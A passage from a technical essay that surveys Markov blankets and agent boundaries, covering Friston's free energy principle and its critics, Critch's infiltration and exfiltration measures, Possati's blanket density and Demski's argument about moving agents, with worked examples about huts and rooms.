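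Friston also divided the blanket into sensory variables, which carry influence inward, and active variables, which carry it outward. For a bacterium, the external variables might be chemical concentrations in the water, the sensory variables the states of its receptors, the active variables the movements of its flagella, and the internal variables the chemistry inside the cell.

Friston and his colleagues express this division with coupled equations, one for each kind of variable. With $\eta$ for external variables, $s$ for sensory, $a$ for active and $\mu$ for internal, the equations are

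$$\begin{aligned} d\eta &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a)\,dt + \text{noise} \\ ds &= f_s(\eta, s, a)\,dt + \text{noise} \\ da &= f_a(s, a, \mu)\,dt + \text{noise} \\ d\mu &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu)\,dt + \text{noise}. \end{aligned}$$

Each function $f$, called a *flow*, gives the direction and speed at which a variable tends to move, and the noise adds random pushes. Internal variables do not appear in the first two equations, and external variables do not appear in the last two, so the inside and the outside can influence each other only through the blanket. A blanket need not be a physical surface. For example, retinal activity and eye position could separate the visual parts of the brain from an object in the room.

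The free energy principle is the claim that a system which persists behind a Markov blanket can be described as inferring the causes of its sensory states. The original mathematical argument for it, which involves a quantity called variational free energy, also assumes that the system has a stationary distribution $p^*$, a probability distribution that stays the same as the system runs. In this distribution, the inside and the outside are supposed to be independent given the blanket:

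$$p^*(\eta, \mu \mid s, a) = p^*(\eta \mid s, a)\,p^*(\mu \mid s, a).$$

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) noticed in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that some works on the principle defined a Markov blanket by the four equations and others by this factorisation. They proved with counterexamples that neither condition implies the other. A system can lack any direct coupling between inside and outside and still have no blanket in its stationary distribution.

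### Two huts in the same air

A model with three variables shows how this happens. Let $b$ be the temperature of the air outdoors, and let $x$ and $y$ be the temperatures of two unheated huts, all measured as differences from their averages. The air temperature drifts back towards its average and each hut drifts towards the temperature of the air. All three receive independent random pushes with a variance of 2 per unit of time:

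$$\begin{aligned} db &= -b\,dt + \text{noise} \\ dx &= (b - x)\,dt + \text{noise} \\ dy &= (b - y)\,dt + \text{noise}. \end{aligned}$$

We can treat one hut as the inside, the other as the outside and the air as the blanket. The huts do not affect each other, so the equations fit Friston's pattern whether we label the air as sensory or active.

In the stationary distribution, the variances and covariances stay constant, which lets us calculate them. For example, the covariance of $x$ and $y$ changes at the rate $\text{Cov}(b,x) + \text{Cov}(b,y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x,y)$, which must be zero. The results are

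$$\text{Var}(b) = 1, \quad \text{Cov}(b,x) = \text{Cov}(b,y) = \tfrac12, \quad \text{Var}(x) = \text{Var}(y) = \tfrac32, \quad \text{Cov}(x,y) = \tfrac12.$$

The huts therefore have a correlation of one third. To find what remains once we know the present air temperature, we subtract the part that $b$ explains:

$$\text{Cov}(x,y \mid b) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14, \qquad \text{Var}(x \mid b) = \tfrac32 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac54.$$

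The *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains given $b$, is $\tfrac14 \div \tfrac54 = 0.2$. Each hut still gives about 0.03 bits of information about the other when the air temperature is known, so the present air temperature is not a Markov blanket.

This happens because the huts retain heat. Each hut's temperature is an average of past air temperatures, with recent ones counting most, plus the effect of its own random disturbances. The average is the same for both huts, and the current air temperature does not fully determine it. If one hut is unusually warm for the current air temperature, the air was probably warmer earlier, so the other hut is probably warm too.

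The whole path of $b$ determines this shared average exactly, so only the huts' own pushes remain uncertain, and these are independent. The air therefore separates the huts if we condition on its whole path, but not if we condition only on its value at one moment.

Weak coupling makes the failure smaller. If each hut drifts towards $c$ times the air temperature instead, the partial correlation is $c^2/(4 + c^2)$, which is 0.0025 when $c$ is 0.1 and 0.96 when $c$ is 10.

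Now replace the air with a room between two other rooms. Heat flows both ways through the walls, and the two outer rooms also lose heat to the outdoors:

$$\begin{aligned} db &= (x + y - 2b)\,dt + \text{noise} \\ dx &= (b - 2x)\,dt + \text{noise} \\ dy &= (b - 2y)\,dt + \text{noise}. \end{aligned}$$

With the same noise as before, $b$ again has a variance of 1 and a covariance of ½ with each neighbour. The outer rooms have a variance of ¾ and a covariance of ¼, so their correlation is one third, the same as for the huts. But here $b$ accounts for all of the ¼ covariance, so the present temperature of the middle room is a perfect blanket.

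### Why coupling and dependence differ

In the row of rooms, each influence has an equally strong influence in the opposite direction. The air, by contrast, affects the huts without responding to them. The mirror image of the huts example is a pair of variables that affect each other directly and yet are independent at every moment:

$$dx = (-x - y)\,dt + \text{noise}, \qquad dy = (x - y)\,dt + \text{noise}.$$

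Here $x$ pushes $y$ up exactly as hard as $y$ pushes $x$ down, and the two effects on their covariance cancel. The pair tends to circle its average state instead of settling there. Physicists call this circling *solenoidal* flow.

The literature on the free energy principle separates solenoidal flow from the rest by writing the flow as

$$f(z) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(z), \qquad \Im(z) = -\ln p^*(z),$$

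where $z$ stands for all the variables together and $\nabla\Im$ points towards less probable states. The matrix $\Gamma$ contains the strength of the noise, and its term pushes the system back towards more probable states. The term with $Q$ moves the system around among equally probable states.

For linear systems, this gives a simple relation between two tables:

$$J = (Q - \Gamma)H.$$

The entries of $J$ give the strength of each direct coupling. $H$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and a zero in $H$ means that two variables are independent given all the others. If $Q$ is zero and the noises are independent, $J$ and $H$ have zeros in the same places, as in the row of rooms. Solenoidal flow mixes the entries of $H$, so a missing coupling no longer guarantees conditional independence. Living systems are out of equilibrium, so we should expect them to have solenoidal flow.

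### How common are blankets at one moment?

Assuming that some solenoidal couplings are absent can restore the link between coupling and independence. But Biehl and colleagues found that one version of this assumption, together with the four equations, removes the direct influence of sensory variables on internal ones and of active variables on external ones. The variables then form a chain in the order external, sensory, active, internal. In the bacterium, the receptors could affect the interior only through the flagella. Biehl and colleagues reasonably question whether the names "sensory" and "active" still make sense.

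Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They limit the principle to blankets that result from *sparse coupling*, which means that no variable responds to all the others. They also rule out solenoidal coupling between the active and internal variables on one side and the sensory and external variables on the other, but allow it within each side. This excludes the huts, because the air has a solenoidal coupling with both, and one of those couplings is ruled out whether we call the air sensory or active. The reply avoids the counterexample, but the principle no longer covers one of the simplest cases of two things separated by a third.

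Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, investigated how many systems are left. They studied linear systems with weak couplings and equal noise, which they considered the most favourable case. To a first approximation, every such system that fits the four equations has a blanket. At the next level of precision, the entry of $H$ that should be zero is

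$$H_{\eta\mu} \approx -\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\left(C_{\eta s}C_{\mu s}^{\top} + C_{\eta a}C_{\mu a}^{\top}\right),$$

where $\varsigma^2$ is the strength of the noise and $C_{\eta s}$, for example, is the strength with which sensory variables drive external ones. Each term multiplies the effect of a blanket variable on the outside by its effect on the inside. The huts fail for this reason, since the air drives both.

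Aguilera and colleagues found exceptions in which the terms happen to cancel. The terms also vanish if influence runs one way around a circle, from the outside to the senses, the inside, the actions and back to the outside, because no blanket variable then drives both the inside and the outside. But with stronger couplings, the blanket generally disappears in this case too. Only perfectly symmetric couplings guarantee a blanket, and they argue that living systems depend on asymmetric ones to regulate their exchange of matter and energy with the environment. They compare the difference between coupling and dependence to a familiar one in neuroscience, where two brain areas may be active together without a nerve fibre linking them.

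These results came from linear systems. Aguilera and colleagues expected nonlinear interactions to make blankets even rarer, but did not prove it. They also criticise the step from blankets to inference. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, dispute part of that criticism, but their objections concern surprisal and free energy and do not overturn the finding that blankets are rare.

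Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived exact conditions for linear systems. If no internal variable $\mu$ directly affects an external variable $\eta$, the two are independent given all the other variables if and only if

$$\sum_{i \neq \eta} Q_{\eta i} H_{i\mu} = 0.$$

Each term describes an indirect route from $\eta$ to $\mu$, combining a solenoidal coupling from $\eta$ to a third variable with a statistical dependence between that variable and $\mu$. For the huts, the only route runs through the air, so the sum is $\tfrac12 \times (-\tfrac13) = -\tfrac16$. Ruling out the solenoidal couplings that Friston and his colleagues forbid simplifies the condition but does not remove it. The remaining solenoidal coupling between the external and sensory variables can still cause a failure if the sensory and internal variables are dependent. Heins and Da Costa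 therefore agree with Aguilera and colleagues that a missing coupling does not guarantee a blanket in general.

They are more optimistic about large systems. If every variable interacts with only a few neighbours, most entries of $Q$ and $H$ should be zero, so the products in the sum should usually be zero too. For example, if a row of $Q$ and a column of $H$ each have ten non-zero entries in random positions, the chance that no two of these entries share a position is about 33% with 100 variables and about 99% with 10,000. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) reports a related result by Sakthivadivel, that many sufficiently large coupled systems have blankets with probability one.

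Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that how far this helps depends on which systems we regard as typical. The argument also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because a sparse $H$ already means that most pairs of variables are independent given the rest. Nor are the non-zero entries likely to fall at random. Two variables on opposite sides of a thin boundary may both interact with the same blanket variable, so their non-zero entries coincide exactly where the blanket must separate inside from outside. The argument is more convincing for parts of the inside and outside that lie far apart.

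Nonlinear systems need a further assumption. Heins and Da Costa show that missing couplings match independence more closely if the solenoidal coupling between two variables does not depend on a third. They think this may hold for neighbouring cells or animals in a group, which interact at short range, but leave checking realistic models to future work.

### From moments to paths

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, distinguish two kinds of Markov blanket. A *time-synchronous* blanket makes the inside and outside of a system independent given the sensory and active variables at one moment. A *time-unrolled* blanket makes them independent given the whole history of those variables. Virgo et al. argue that we rarely have reason to expect a time-synchronous blanket and often have reason not to, whereas a time-unrolled blanket exists under mild assumptions.

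If a system has memory, its present sensory and active variables may fail to separate its inside from its outside. Suppose a squirrel buries a nut and goes away. What it now sees and does may reveal nothing about the nut, but the state of its brain is still correlated with the nut's location, which is why its memory is useful. The complete history of its senses and movements includes the burial, so it can account for the correlation.

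The four equations make the argument precise. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston writes the probability of a path as proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{A}}$. The quantity $\mathcal{A}$, called the *action*, adds up how far the system's movements depart from its flow over time. If the noises are independent, every variable contributes its own term. The terms for the external and sensory variables contain no internal variables, and the terms for the active and internal variables contain no external ones. The action therefore splits in two:

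$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_1(\eta, s, a) + \mathcal{A}_2(s, a, \mu).$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the probability of a path splits into one factor without $\mu$ and another without $\eta$. The paths of $\eta$ and $\mu$ are therefore independent given the paths of $s$ and $a$, provided that $\eta$ and $\mu$ were also independent at the start given the blanket. The argument works without linear equations, restrictions on solenoidal flow or a stationary distribution. This makes paths an attractive basis for the free energy principle. *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes a version for systems that never reach a steady state, and *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) also restates the principle in terms of paths.

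Knowing more of the blanket's history does not always help, however. In the row of three rooms, the present temperature of the middle room separates its neighbours perfectly, but if we know its whole path up to the present, the neighbours' temperatures have a correlation of about −0.05. This happens because the middle room responds to both neighbours, so its past temperatures are common effects of the two. If it warmed up unexpectedly, at least one neighbour was probably warm, and learning that one was makes it less likely that the other was too. Friston's equations avoid this problem because no blanket variable responds directly to both sides. Sensory variables do not respond directly to the inside, nor active variables to the outside. The argument about paths therefore requires this division of the blanket, which also serves to describe perception and action.

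With this solution, however, the boundary becomes a long record that an observer cannot see at a single moment. To separate a squirrel from its surroundings, we may need everything it has sensed and done since before it buried the nut. Garrabrant reached a similar conclusion from finite factored sets when he suggested that an agent's boundary may include the history of its development.

Definitions based on paths also give each variable a fixed role for as long as the equations apply. Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) instead allows the members of a blanket to change.

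### Tools or real boundaries?

Even where a blanket exists, it may not be the boundary of an agent. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature on the free energy principle confuses two ideas. A *Pearl blanket* is a feature of a scientist's model that shows which variables the scientist can ignore. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its environment. They think Pearl blankets are useful but don't settle philosophical questions, and that Friston blankets could do so only with assumptions beyond the mathematics.

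Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a 2018 article by Allen and Friston confuses a model of a system's boundary with the boundary itself. On one page, Allen and Friston write that the boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which could refer to a model. On the next, they write that the system's existence depends on "conserving its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Bruineberg and colleagues compare this to confusing a map with the territory it represents.

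Bruineberg and colleagues' most concrete objection uses the knee-jerk reflex. Suppose that the brain's command $C$ is internal to the patient and the firing of the spinal neurons $S$ is active. Pearl's rule then puts the doctor's hammer in the patient's blanket, because it is the other parent of $S$. We could instead treat the spinal neurons as internal and the movement of the leg as active, but then the stranger's kick joins the blanket for the same reason. Nothing in the graph distinguishes the agent's own causes from outside ones. Bruineberg and colleagues found that Friston and others treat variables like the hammer and the kick inconsistently, classing them as sensory or active in some texts and leaving them out in others.

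This objection is stronger against Pearl's rule than against the four equations. A modeller using the equations does not have to start from a variable's parents and children, and external variables cannot directly affect active ones. If the hammer is external, the spinal neurons it excites cannot be active variables. But the equations do not determine which variables are internal, so the modeller still has to choose. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that half a cell can have a blanket, just as a whole cell can.

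The position of the blanket also depends on how detailed the model is. The hammer in fact strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spinal cord. A more detailed model would place the sensory variables elsewhere along this chain, and one can nearly always find a cause closer to the brain. Scientists usually choose the simplest model that fits their data, so where they place the blanket depends partly on what they can measure. For example, they cannot find a blanket around a single neuron using a brain scan that averages over many.

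Bruineberg and colleagues relate this to two research projects. In *inference with a model*, a scientist uses a model to learn about a system, or an animal uses one to learn about its surroundings. Blankets in such a model are tools for its user. In *inference within a model*, a theorist asks when one part of a modelled world can be said to infer the state of another part. Friston's primordial soup simulation belongs to the second project. Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston counted the electrochemical effects between particles but ignored the mechanical forces, without explaining why. They also note that it is unsurprising that the blanket surrounded the internal particles, because the forces have a short range. They suggest the simulation could still be valuable as an idealised model of how a boundary emerges.

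The article appeared in 2022 with 35 commentaries. Some, including those by Nave and by Aguilera and Buckley, go further in their criticism and doubt that organisms have such blankets at all. One commentator defends realism by denying that a theory of agents should give each agent a single boundary. On this view, applying a theory to a particular case requires extra assumptions, which can be well founded. This is a good reply to the complaint that blankets can be drawn in many places, because a cell, an organ and an animal can all have real boundaries even though they overlap. But it also means that the blanket alone does not identify the agent.

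Another commentator argues that there is only one kind of blanket, and that its meaning depends on the model that contains it. A blanket can be a physical surface if the model includes positions in space and interactions that weaken with distance, as the soup model did. In a model of the knee-jerk reflex that includes people's intentions, a blanket need not be a surface. This view removes the need for two kinds of blanket, but the commentator largely concedes that the interpretation comes from the model, not the definition.

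Blankets are still less arbitrary than the comparison with a map may suggest. Once a modeller has chosen the variables and decided whether to consider a moment or a path, the system's behaviour determines whether those variables form a blanket. A modeller cannot simply decide that the present air temperature separates the two huts, because measurements would show the remaining correlation of 0.2. But the same measurements could also test a blanket around half a hut, and they would give no reason to prefer a blanket around the whole hut.

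## How can leaks across a boundary be measured?

Few real boundaries are perfect. Viruses get into people's lungs without being sensed, and heat gets through the walls of a house. Conditional mutual information is zero when a boundary separates its two sides perfectly, and otherwise gives the size of the leak in bits. Andrew Critch uses it to measure the information that crosses a boundary at each time step. Luca Possati later proposed using it to grade how well each point in space is shielded from its surroundings.

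### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its inside from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The boundary and the inside together make decisions that maintain all these properties. Critch avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic.

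Critch models the world as a Markov chain. The state $W_t$ contains every detail of the world at time $t$. The chain's transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states determine a distribution $\phi$ over complete histories.

Each state of the world splits into internal variables $V_t$ (which Critch calls the viscera), active variables $A_t$, sensory variables $P_t$ (his "passive boundary") and external variables $E_t$. Together, the four fully determine the state without overlap, but they need not correspond to separate regions of space. The inside mainly controls the active variables, and the outside mainly controls the sensory ones.

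If the boundary is perfect, the external variables have no direct effect on the next internal and active variables, and the internal variables have no direct effect on the next sensory and external ones. Friston's four equations impose the same restrictions in continuous time. Critch measures how far a system departs from them:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{Infil}(\phi) &= \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big) \\ \text{Exfil}(\phi) &= \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big). \end{aligned}$$

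$\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the values from all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. *Infiltration* is the extra information about what the system will do next that an observer gains from seeing the outside, when they already know the system's present state, including what it senses. *Exfiltration* is the extra information about what will happen next at the senses and beyond that an observer gains from seeing the inside, when they already know the boundary and the outside. Critch calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket", approximate because the boundary may leak a little, and directed because the active variables carry influence outward and the sensory variables carry it inward.

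Suppose that the external variable is a new toss of a fair coin at every step. With probability 0.1, the system's single internal bit copies the coin directly, bypassing the senses. Otherwise the bit is random. It therefore matches the coin with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, and the infiltration per step is

$$1 + 0.55\log_2 0.55 + 0.45\log_2 0.45 \approx 0.007 \text{ bits}.$$

If the internal bit always copies the coin, the infiltration is 1 bit per step. When the copying probability is small, the infiltration grows with its square, so doubling the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the infiltration to about 0.029 bits.

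Now suppose a sensor copies the coin and the internal bit copies the sensor one step later. There is no infiltration, because the coin affects the internal bit only through the sensor. But if an observer records only every second step, the coin seems to set the internal bit directly, and the infiltration is 1 bit per recorded step. Critch leaves the length of the time step to future work and doubts that it is crucial, but in this example it determines whether the infiltration is zero.

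### Influence without dependence

Critch's measure handles memory better than a Markov blanket defined at a single moment. His formula for infiltration takes the inside's present state as given, so a squirrel's memory of where it buried a nut does not count as a new leak.

The two huts in the previous section also pass Critch's test. Each hut's next temperature depends only on its own present temperature and the air, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, even though the present air temperature is not a Markov blanket.

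The row of three rooms gives the opposite result, a perfect blanket with a leak. The present temperature of the middle room is the blanket, but the middle room responds directly to both of its neighbours. If we class it as active, the external room affects an active variable directly, which is infiltration. If we class it as sensory, the internal room affects a sensory variable directly, which is exfiltration. Either way, the leak is about 0.18 bits per unit of time for short time steps. A perfect Markov blanket is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing leaks.

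### Decisions that preserve the boundary

To say what it means for a system to make decisions, Critch introduces a *decision rule*. The rule takes the system's present internal, active and sensory states and gives probabilities for its next internal and active states:

$$r : V \times A \times P \to \Delta(V \times A),$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the set of probability distributions. The rule could be as simple as a thermostat's or as complicated as a large neural network. It ignores the external state, which may in fact affect what the system does next.

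The *description error* is the gap between the rule's probabilities and the true ones. One way to measure it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, from predicting the system with the rule instead of the true probabilities.

If the description error is zero at every step, the rule gives the true probabilities. Since the rule ignores the external state, the true probabilities cannot depend on that state either, so infiltration is zero. Infiltration can also be zero when the error is not, because a bad rule can misdescribe a sealed system. If the error is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the infiltration at each step equals the lowest error that any rule can achieve. In the example with the leaky bit, the best rule predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability and has an error of 0.007 bits. A rule that gives 1 a probability of 75% has an error of about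 0.21 bits, almost all of it due to poor prediction rather than the leak.

A rule can describe a system with little error even if the system decides badly. The rule "fly towards the light" may describe a moth perfectly until the moth flies into a flame and dies. Critch therefore asks for a rule that remains a *good fit*, with a small total error over an interval of time. For this, infiltration must stay low, and the system's own decisions must not soon make the rule false. Critch acknowledges that this requirement is circular, because the system's decisions have to preserve the features that let us describe it as making those decisions.

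The environment has a corresponding *situation rule*, which predicts the next sensory and external states from the current active, sensory and external ones. For this rule to remain accurate, exfiltration must stay low and the environment must stay hospitable. Critch suggests this could define what it means for a living system to have a niche.

His definition thus includes the upkeep of a boundary, which Cartesian frames and finite factored sets leave out. But the formal condition is weaker than the verbal one, because it requires only that a rule continue to fit, not that the system's decisions be the reason it fits. A rock in a desert seems to meet the formal condition. The outside affects the rock's interior only through its surface, and a simple rule for how it warms and cools could fit for centuries, although the rock does nothing to preserve itself. Excluding the rock would require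 comparing what happens with what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. Active inference also offers an account of self-maintenance, but Critch rejects its assumption that organisms minimise free energy, partly because many organisms settle for what is good enough.

### When is a crossing a violation?

Some things cross a boundary without harming the system inside. Critch gives the example of two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule continues to operate and leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. A crossing that does not respect Bailey's decision rule would be a violation.

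*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's definition, instead equates violation with infiltration. This seems too broad, because a vaccine that a person asks for and a virus that they breathe in both get inside without passing through the senses, but only the virus enters regardless of the person's decisions. Critch's distinction between violation and infiltration fits such cases better, but his formula for infiltration can't capture it, because the formula measures only how many bits enter and not whether the system's decision rule let them in.

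Even a welcome exchange can make a decision rule fit worse. Bailey's rule can predict that Bailey will open up, but not which DNA will arrive, because the rule does not depend on the external state. The size of the effect depends on whether we average infiltration over the time steps or take the maximum. If 1,000 bits enter in one step out of 10,000 and none enter in the others, the average is 0.1 bits but the maximum is 1,000. Under the maximum, a single exchange would give a paramecium's boundary a very poor score for its whole life. A modeller could avoid this by counting the opening as a sensory channel, but then an opening forced by an attacker might also count as one.

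Critch hoped the definition would help with eight problems in AI safety, such as confining an AI system to approved output channels, building one that accepts correction, and limiting its side effects. He also speculated that colonies of living systems tend to develop norms of respect for boundaries. He reasoned that mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everyone, whereas preferences differ between organisms.

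### Garrabrant's objections

In the comments on Critch's essay, Garrabrant praised the directed arrows and said they had shown him how serious a mistake his symmetrical way of thinking was. But he objected to dividing the boundary into an active part and a sensory part that do not overlap. He proposed defining the active part as the smallest part containing all the information flowing from the inside, and the perceptive part as the smallest containing all the information flowing from the outside. The two could then overlap.

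Critch replied that his definition already allows active features to be a little passive and vice versa, since it depends only on which side has more control. To decide borderline cases, he suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among the contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the contributors could join. Each boundary feature would go to the side with more credit for it.

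Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an old draft, but he still found the strict division unrealistic, because some features may be controlled by both sides and others by neither. The row of rooms supports his objection, since the middle room responds equally to both neighbours. Each neighbour gets half the credit, so the Shapley value cannot settle whether the room is active or sensory. That classification determines whether the same flow of heat counts as infiltration or exfiltration.

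Garrabrant also objected to describing a boundary as something that persists through linear time, because he regards both time and boundaries as mostly a matter of which variables screen off which others. In his essay, Critch defends using linear time by saying that he is knowingly leaving out relativity and quantum mechanics, and that he does not think this makes his concept of a boundary useless. This is a reasonable answer to an objection from physics, but it does not address the connection Garrabrant sees between time and screening off.

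Another difficulty, which Garrabrant raises in *Boundaries vs Frames*, is that dividing the world into physical objects may not give the right boundary for an organism that its environment predicts. For example, suppose two copies of a deterministic program start in the same state and run in sealed boxes. Nothing passes between them, so Critch's measure correctly gives zero infiltration and exfiltration at every step. But anyone who reads one copy's memory also knows the other's, so in a sense neither copy is independent of its surroundings, and the measure doesn't capture this.

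### Which histories count?

Infiltration also depends on the distribution $\phi$ over histories. For the internal bit that always copies the external coin, infiltration is 1 bit per step if the coin is fair, about 0.08 bits if it lands heads only 1% of the time, and zero if it always lands tails. The mechanism is the same in all three cases, but a leak does not show up if the outside never varies.

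A critic of Critch's definition raises this problem for Lenia, a simulated world like the Game of Life but with continuous values, in which some patterns hold together as they move. If $\phi$ contains only histories in which one such pattern, a glider, crosses an empty world, many arbitrary ways of dividing that world will show little infiltration or exfiltration. If $\phi$ also contains histories in which the glider meets projectiles or other patterns, these arbitrary boundaries should leak. But someone then has to choose which encounters to include and how likely they are.

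The critic argues that the distribution should follow from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food. A causal model of those mechanisms would then be the better starting point. An observer can test such a model with *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to one variable while watching the others. An experimenter who sets the coin to heads and then to tails will see the internal bit change with it, even if the coin rarely lands heads by itself.

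Interventions also help when the outside varies but can be inferred from the boundary. In Kennaway's simulated controller, the sensed value and the output together determine the disturbance exactly. If the disturbance also interfered with the controller's electronics, bypassing the sensor, infiltration would still be zero, because an observer of the boundary would already know the disturbance. An experimenter could find the fault by changing the disturbance while holding the sensed value fixed.

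Some choice of histories remains, because someone still has to decide which interventions are realistic. An extreme intervention, such as dropping an animal into the sun, would destroy any animal's boundary. But a list of mechanisms that an animal could encounter is easier to justify than a probability for every possible history of the world.

### A blanket at every point

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, measures separation across space instead of from one moment to the next. Around each point $x$, he counts everything within a fixed distance as internal, everything in the surrounding ring as the blanket and everything farther away as external. In his simulations, the inner radius is 0.1 and the outer radius 0.2. With $V$, $B$ and $E$ for the three groups, the *Markov blanket density* at $x$ is

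$$\rho(x) = 1 - \frac{I(V;E \mid B)}{I(V;E)}.$$

The fraction is how much of the information shared by the inside and outside remains once we know the blanket's state. A density of 1 means that none of it remains, and a density of 0 means that all of it does.

This formula compares variables without any time lag, so it can disagree with Critch's measure. The density is about 0.65 for the huts, with the air as the blanket, and 1 for the row of rooms. By Critch's measure, there is a leak in the rooms and none in the huts.

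The density can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a blanket can create dependence. Suppose an internal bit and an external bit agree 60% of the time and the blanket records whether they agree. Each bit alone gives about 0.03 bits of information about the other, but it gives 1 bit once the blanket is known, so the formula yields about −33. Possati replaces such values with the nearest value he allows, which is 0.001 in his simulations. He also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, so a patch of random noise unrelated to its surroundings gets the highest allowed score, the same as a perfectly shielded cell.

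Possati uses the density to modify active inference. In his model, an agent at position $x$ moves in the direction that reduces its free energy $F$, at a speed that depends on the local density:

$$\dot{x} = -\big(1 - \rho(x)\big)\,\nabla F(x).$$

The agent slows down as the density approaches 1 and stops at 1. Possati concludes that a perfect blanket blocks inference, although the original free energy principle assumes one. He argues that once the blanket is fixed, changes outside cannot affect the inside. But in perception the blanket is not fixed, since changes outside alter the senses. Information can still pass through a perfect blanket, which only rules out information that bypasses the boundary. The row of rooms, for example, has a density of 1, yet each outer room's temperature carries about 0.085 bits about the other's.

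According to one of Possati's theorems, agents that reduce their free energy also move towards places with lower density, where they are more strongly coupled to their surroundings. The theorem assumes that, as free energy falls, the total information between inside and outside shrinks proportionally faster than the part that bypasses the blanket. By the definition of density, this is the same as assuming that density falls. Where the assumption fails, an agent can become more isolated as it reduces its free energy. Possati calls such places "epistemic traps" and suggests social anxiety as an example.

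### Can the assignment change?

Under Possati's measure, the same place can be internal relative to one point, part of the blanket relative to another and external relative to a third. He says that the density does not fix which regions belong to which agents, and that one place can belong to the blankets of different systems at different times. But the measure is this flexible because it does not identify any agent. Its two radii stay the same whether the point lies in a bacterium, a whale or empty water. The density also depends only on position, so Possati's agent can gradually learn the map of densities, but the map does not change as the agent moves.

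Critch's measure describes a particular system, but the functions that pick out its internal, active, sensory and external variables are the same at every time step. These variables can be any features of the world, so a fixed function could in principle pick out whatever matter currently makes up an animal, much as a variable in a factored set can follow an agent from one patch of ground to another. Critch does not explain how to find such functions. Measuring infiltration and exfiltration can only test a division that someone has already proposed.

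A commenter on Critch's essay asks how to make sense of a baby, which gradually acquires its boundaries, or a dying person, who gradually loses them. Critch's definition can partly handle both cases, because a decision rule only has to fit over a chosen time interval, and its error can grow or shrink near the ends. But the list of what counts as inside has to be complete from the start of that interval.

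## Can a fixed set of variables follow an agent that moves?

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat argued that no fixed list of patches of ground can define the inside of a moving agent if the agent's route depends on what it senses. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) used this argument to conclude that Markov blankets can't represent agents' boundaries. He later withdrew that conclusion, but part of the argument still holds.

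### Three cells and a light

In a simple example, an agent is in the middle of a row of three cells at time 0, and a light is green or red with equal probability. The agent steps left if the light is green and right if it is red. A physical causal graph of this world has a node for the light and a node for each cell at each time. The value of a cell's node describes the cell's contents, either empty air or the agent in some condition.

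No fixed set of nodes contains all of the agent and nothing else, whether the light is green or red. The middle cell at time 0 clearly belongs in the set. At time 1, including only the left cell captures the agent if the light is green, but only empty air if it is red. Including only the right cell has the opposite problem. Including both always captures the agent but also an empty cell, and including neither misses the agent.

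The problem gets worse with time. On a longer row with a new light at every step, the agent could be in any of $n+1$ cells after $n$ steps. A set of nodes certain to contain it at every step must include $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ nodes, but the agent occupies only $n+1$ of them. After 10 steps it has occupied 11 of 66 nodes, and after 100 steps, 101 of 5,151.

*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, an imagined dialogue based on a real conversation, gives the example of a grasshopper that might hop in either of two directions, so that a Markov blanket must either include some empty air or leave out part of the grasshopper. It also reports that three other researchers strongly disagreed with the criticism.

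The argument needs only a model in which more than one path is possible. If the path is certain, as with a train that keeps to a timetable, a list of nodes can follow the movement by including the middle cell at time 0, the right cell at time 1 and the next cell along at time 2. If the path is uncertain, the argument rules out assignments that change on a schedule as well as fixed ones. Sensing is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem to arise. A leaf in an unpredictable wind raises it, but an agent that would respond to a red light does not if the light is always green, because its path is then certain.

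It also does not use conditional independence. The larger set of cells may well have a Markov blanket, but that set is not the agent. The same reasoning applies to any definition that lists in advance the places an agent will occupy.

### Why knowing the path does not help

Demski argues that we can't find a moving agent's boundary by waiting to see where it goes and then drawing the Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a property of a probability distribution, which describes the world before we learn the variables' values. Once we know every value, learning about one variable can't change our beliefs about another, so every set of nodes is trivially a blanket, including one that contains half the agent and some air.

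If we learn only the colour of the light, some things remain uncertain. Given a green light, we know the agent's path but perhaps not whether it is hungry, so independence is still a nontrivial condition. There may be a blanket around the left cell given a green light and another around the right cell given a red one. But these blankets belong to different conditional distributions, and to combine them we need a variable that refers to the left cell when the light is green and the right cell when it is red.

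### Skin temperature, wherever the skin is

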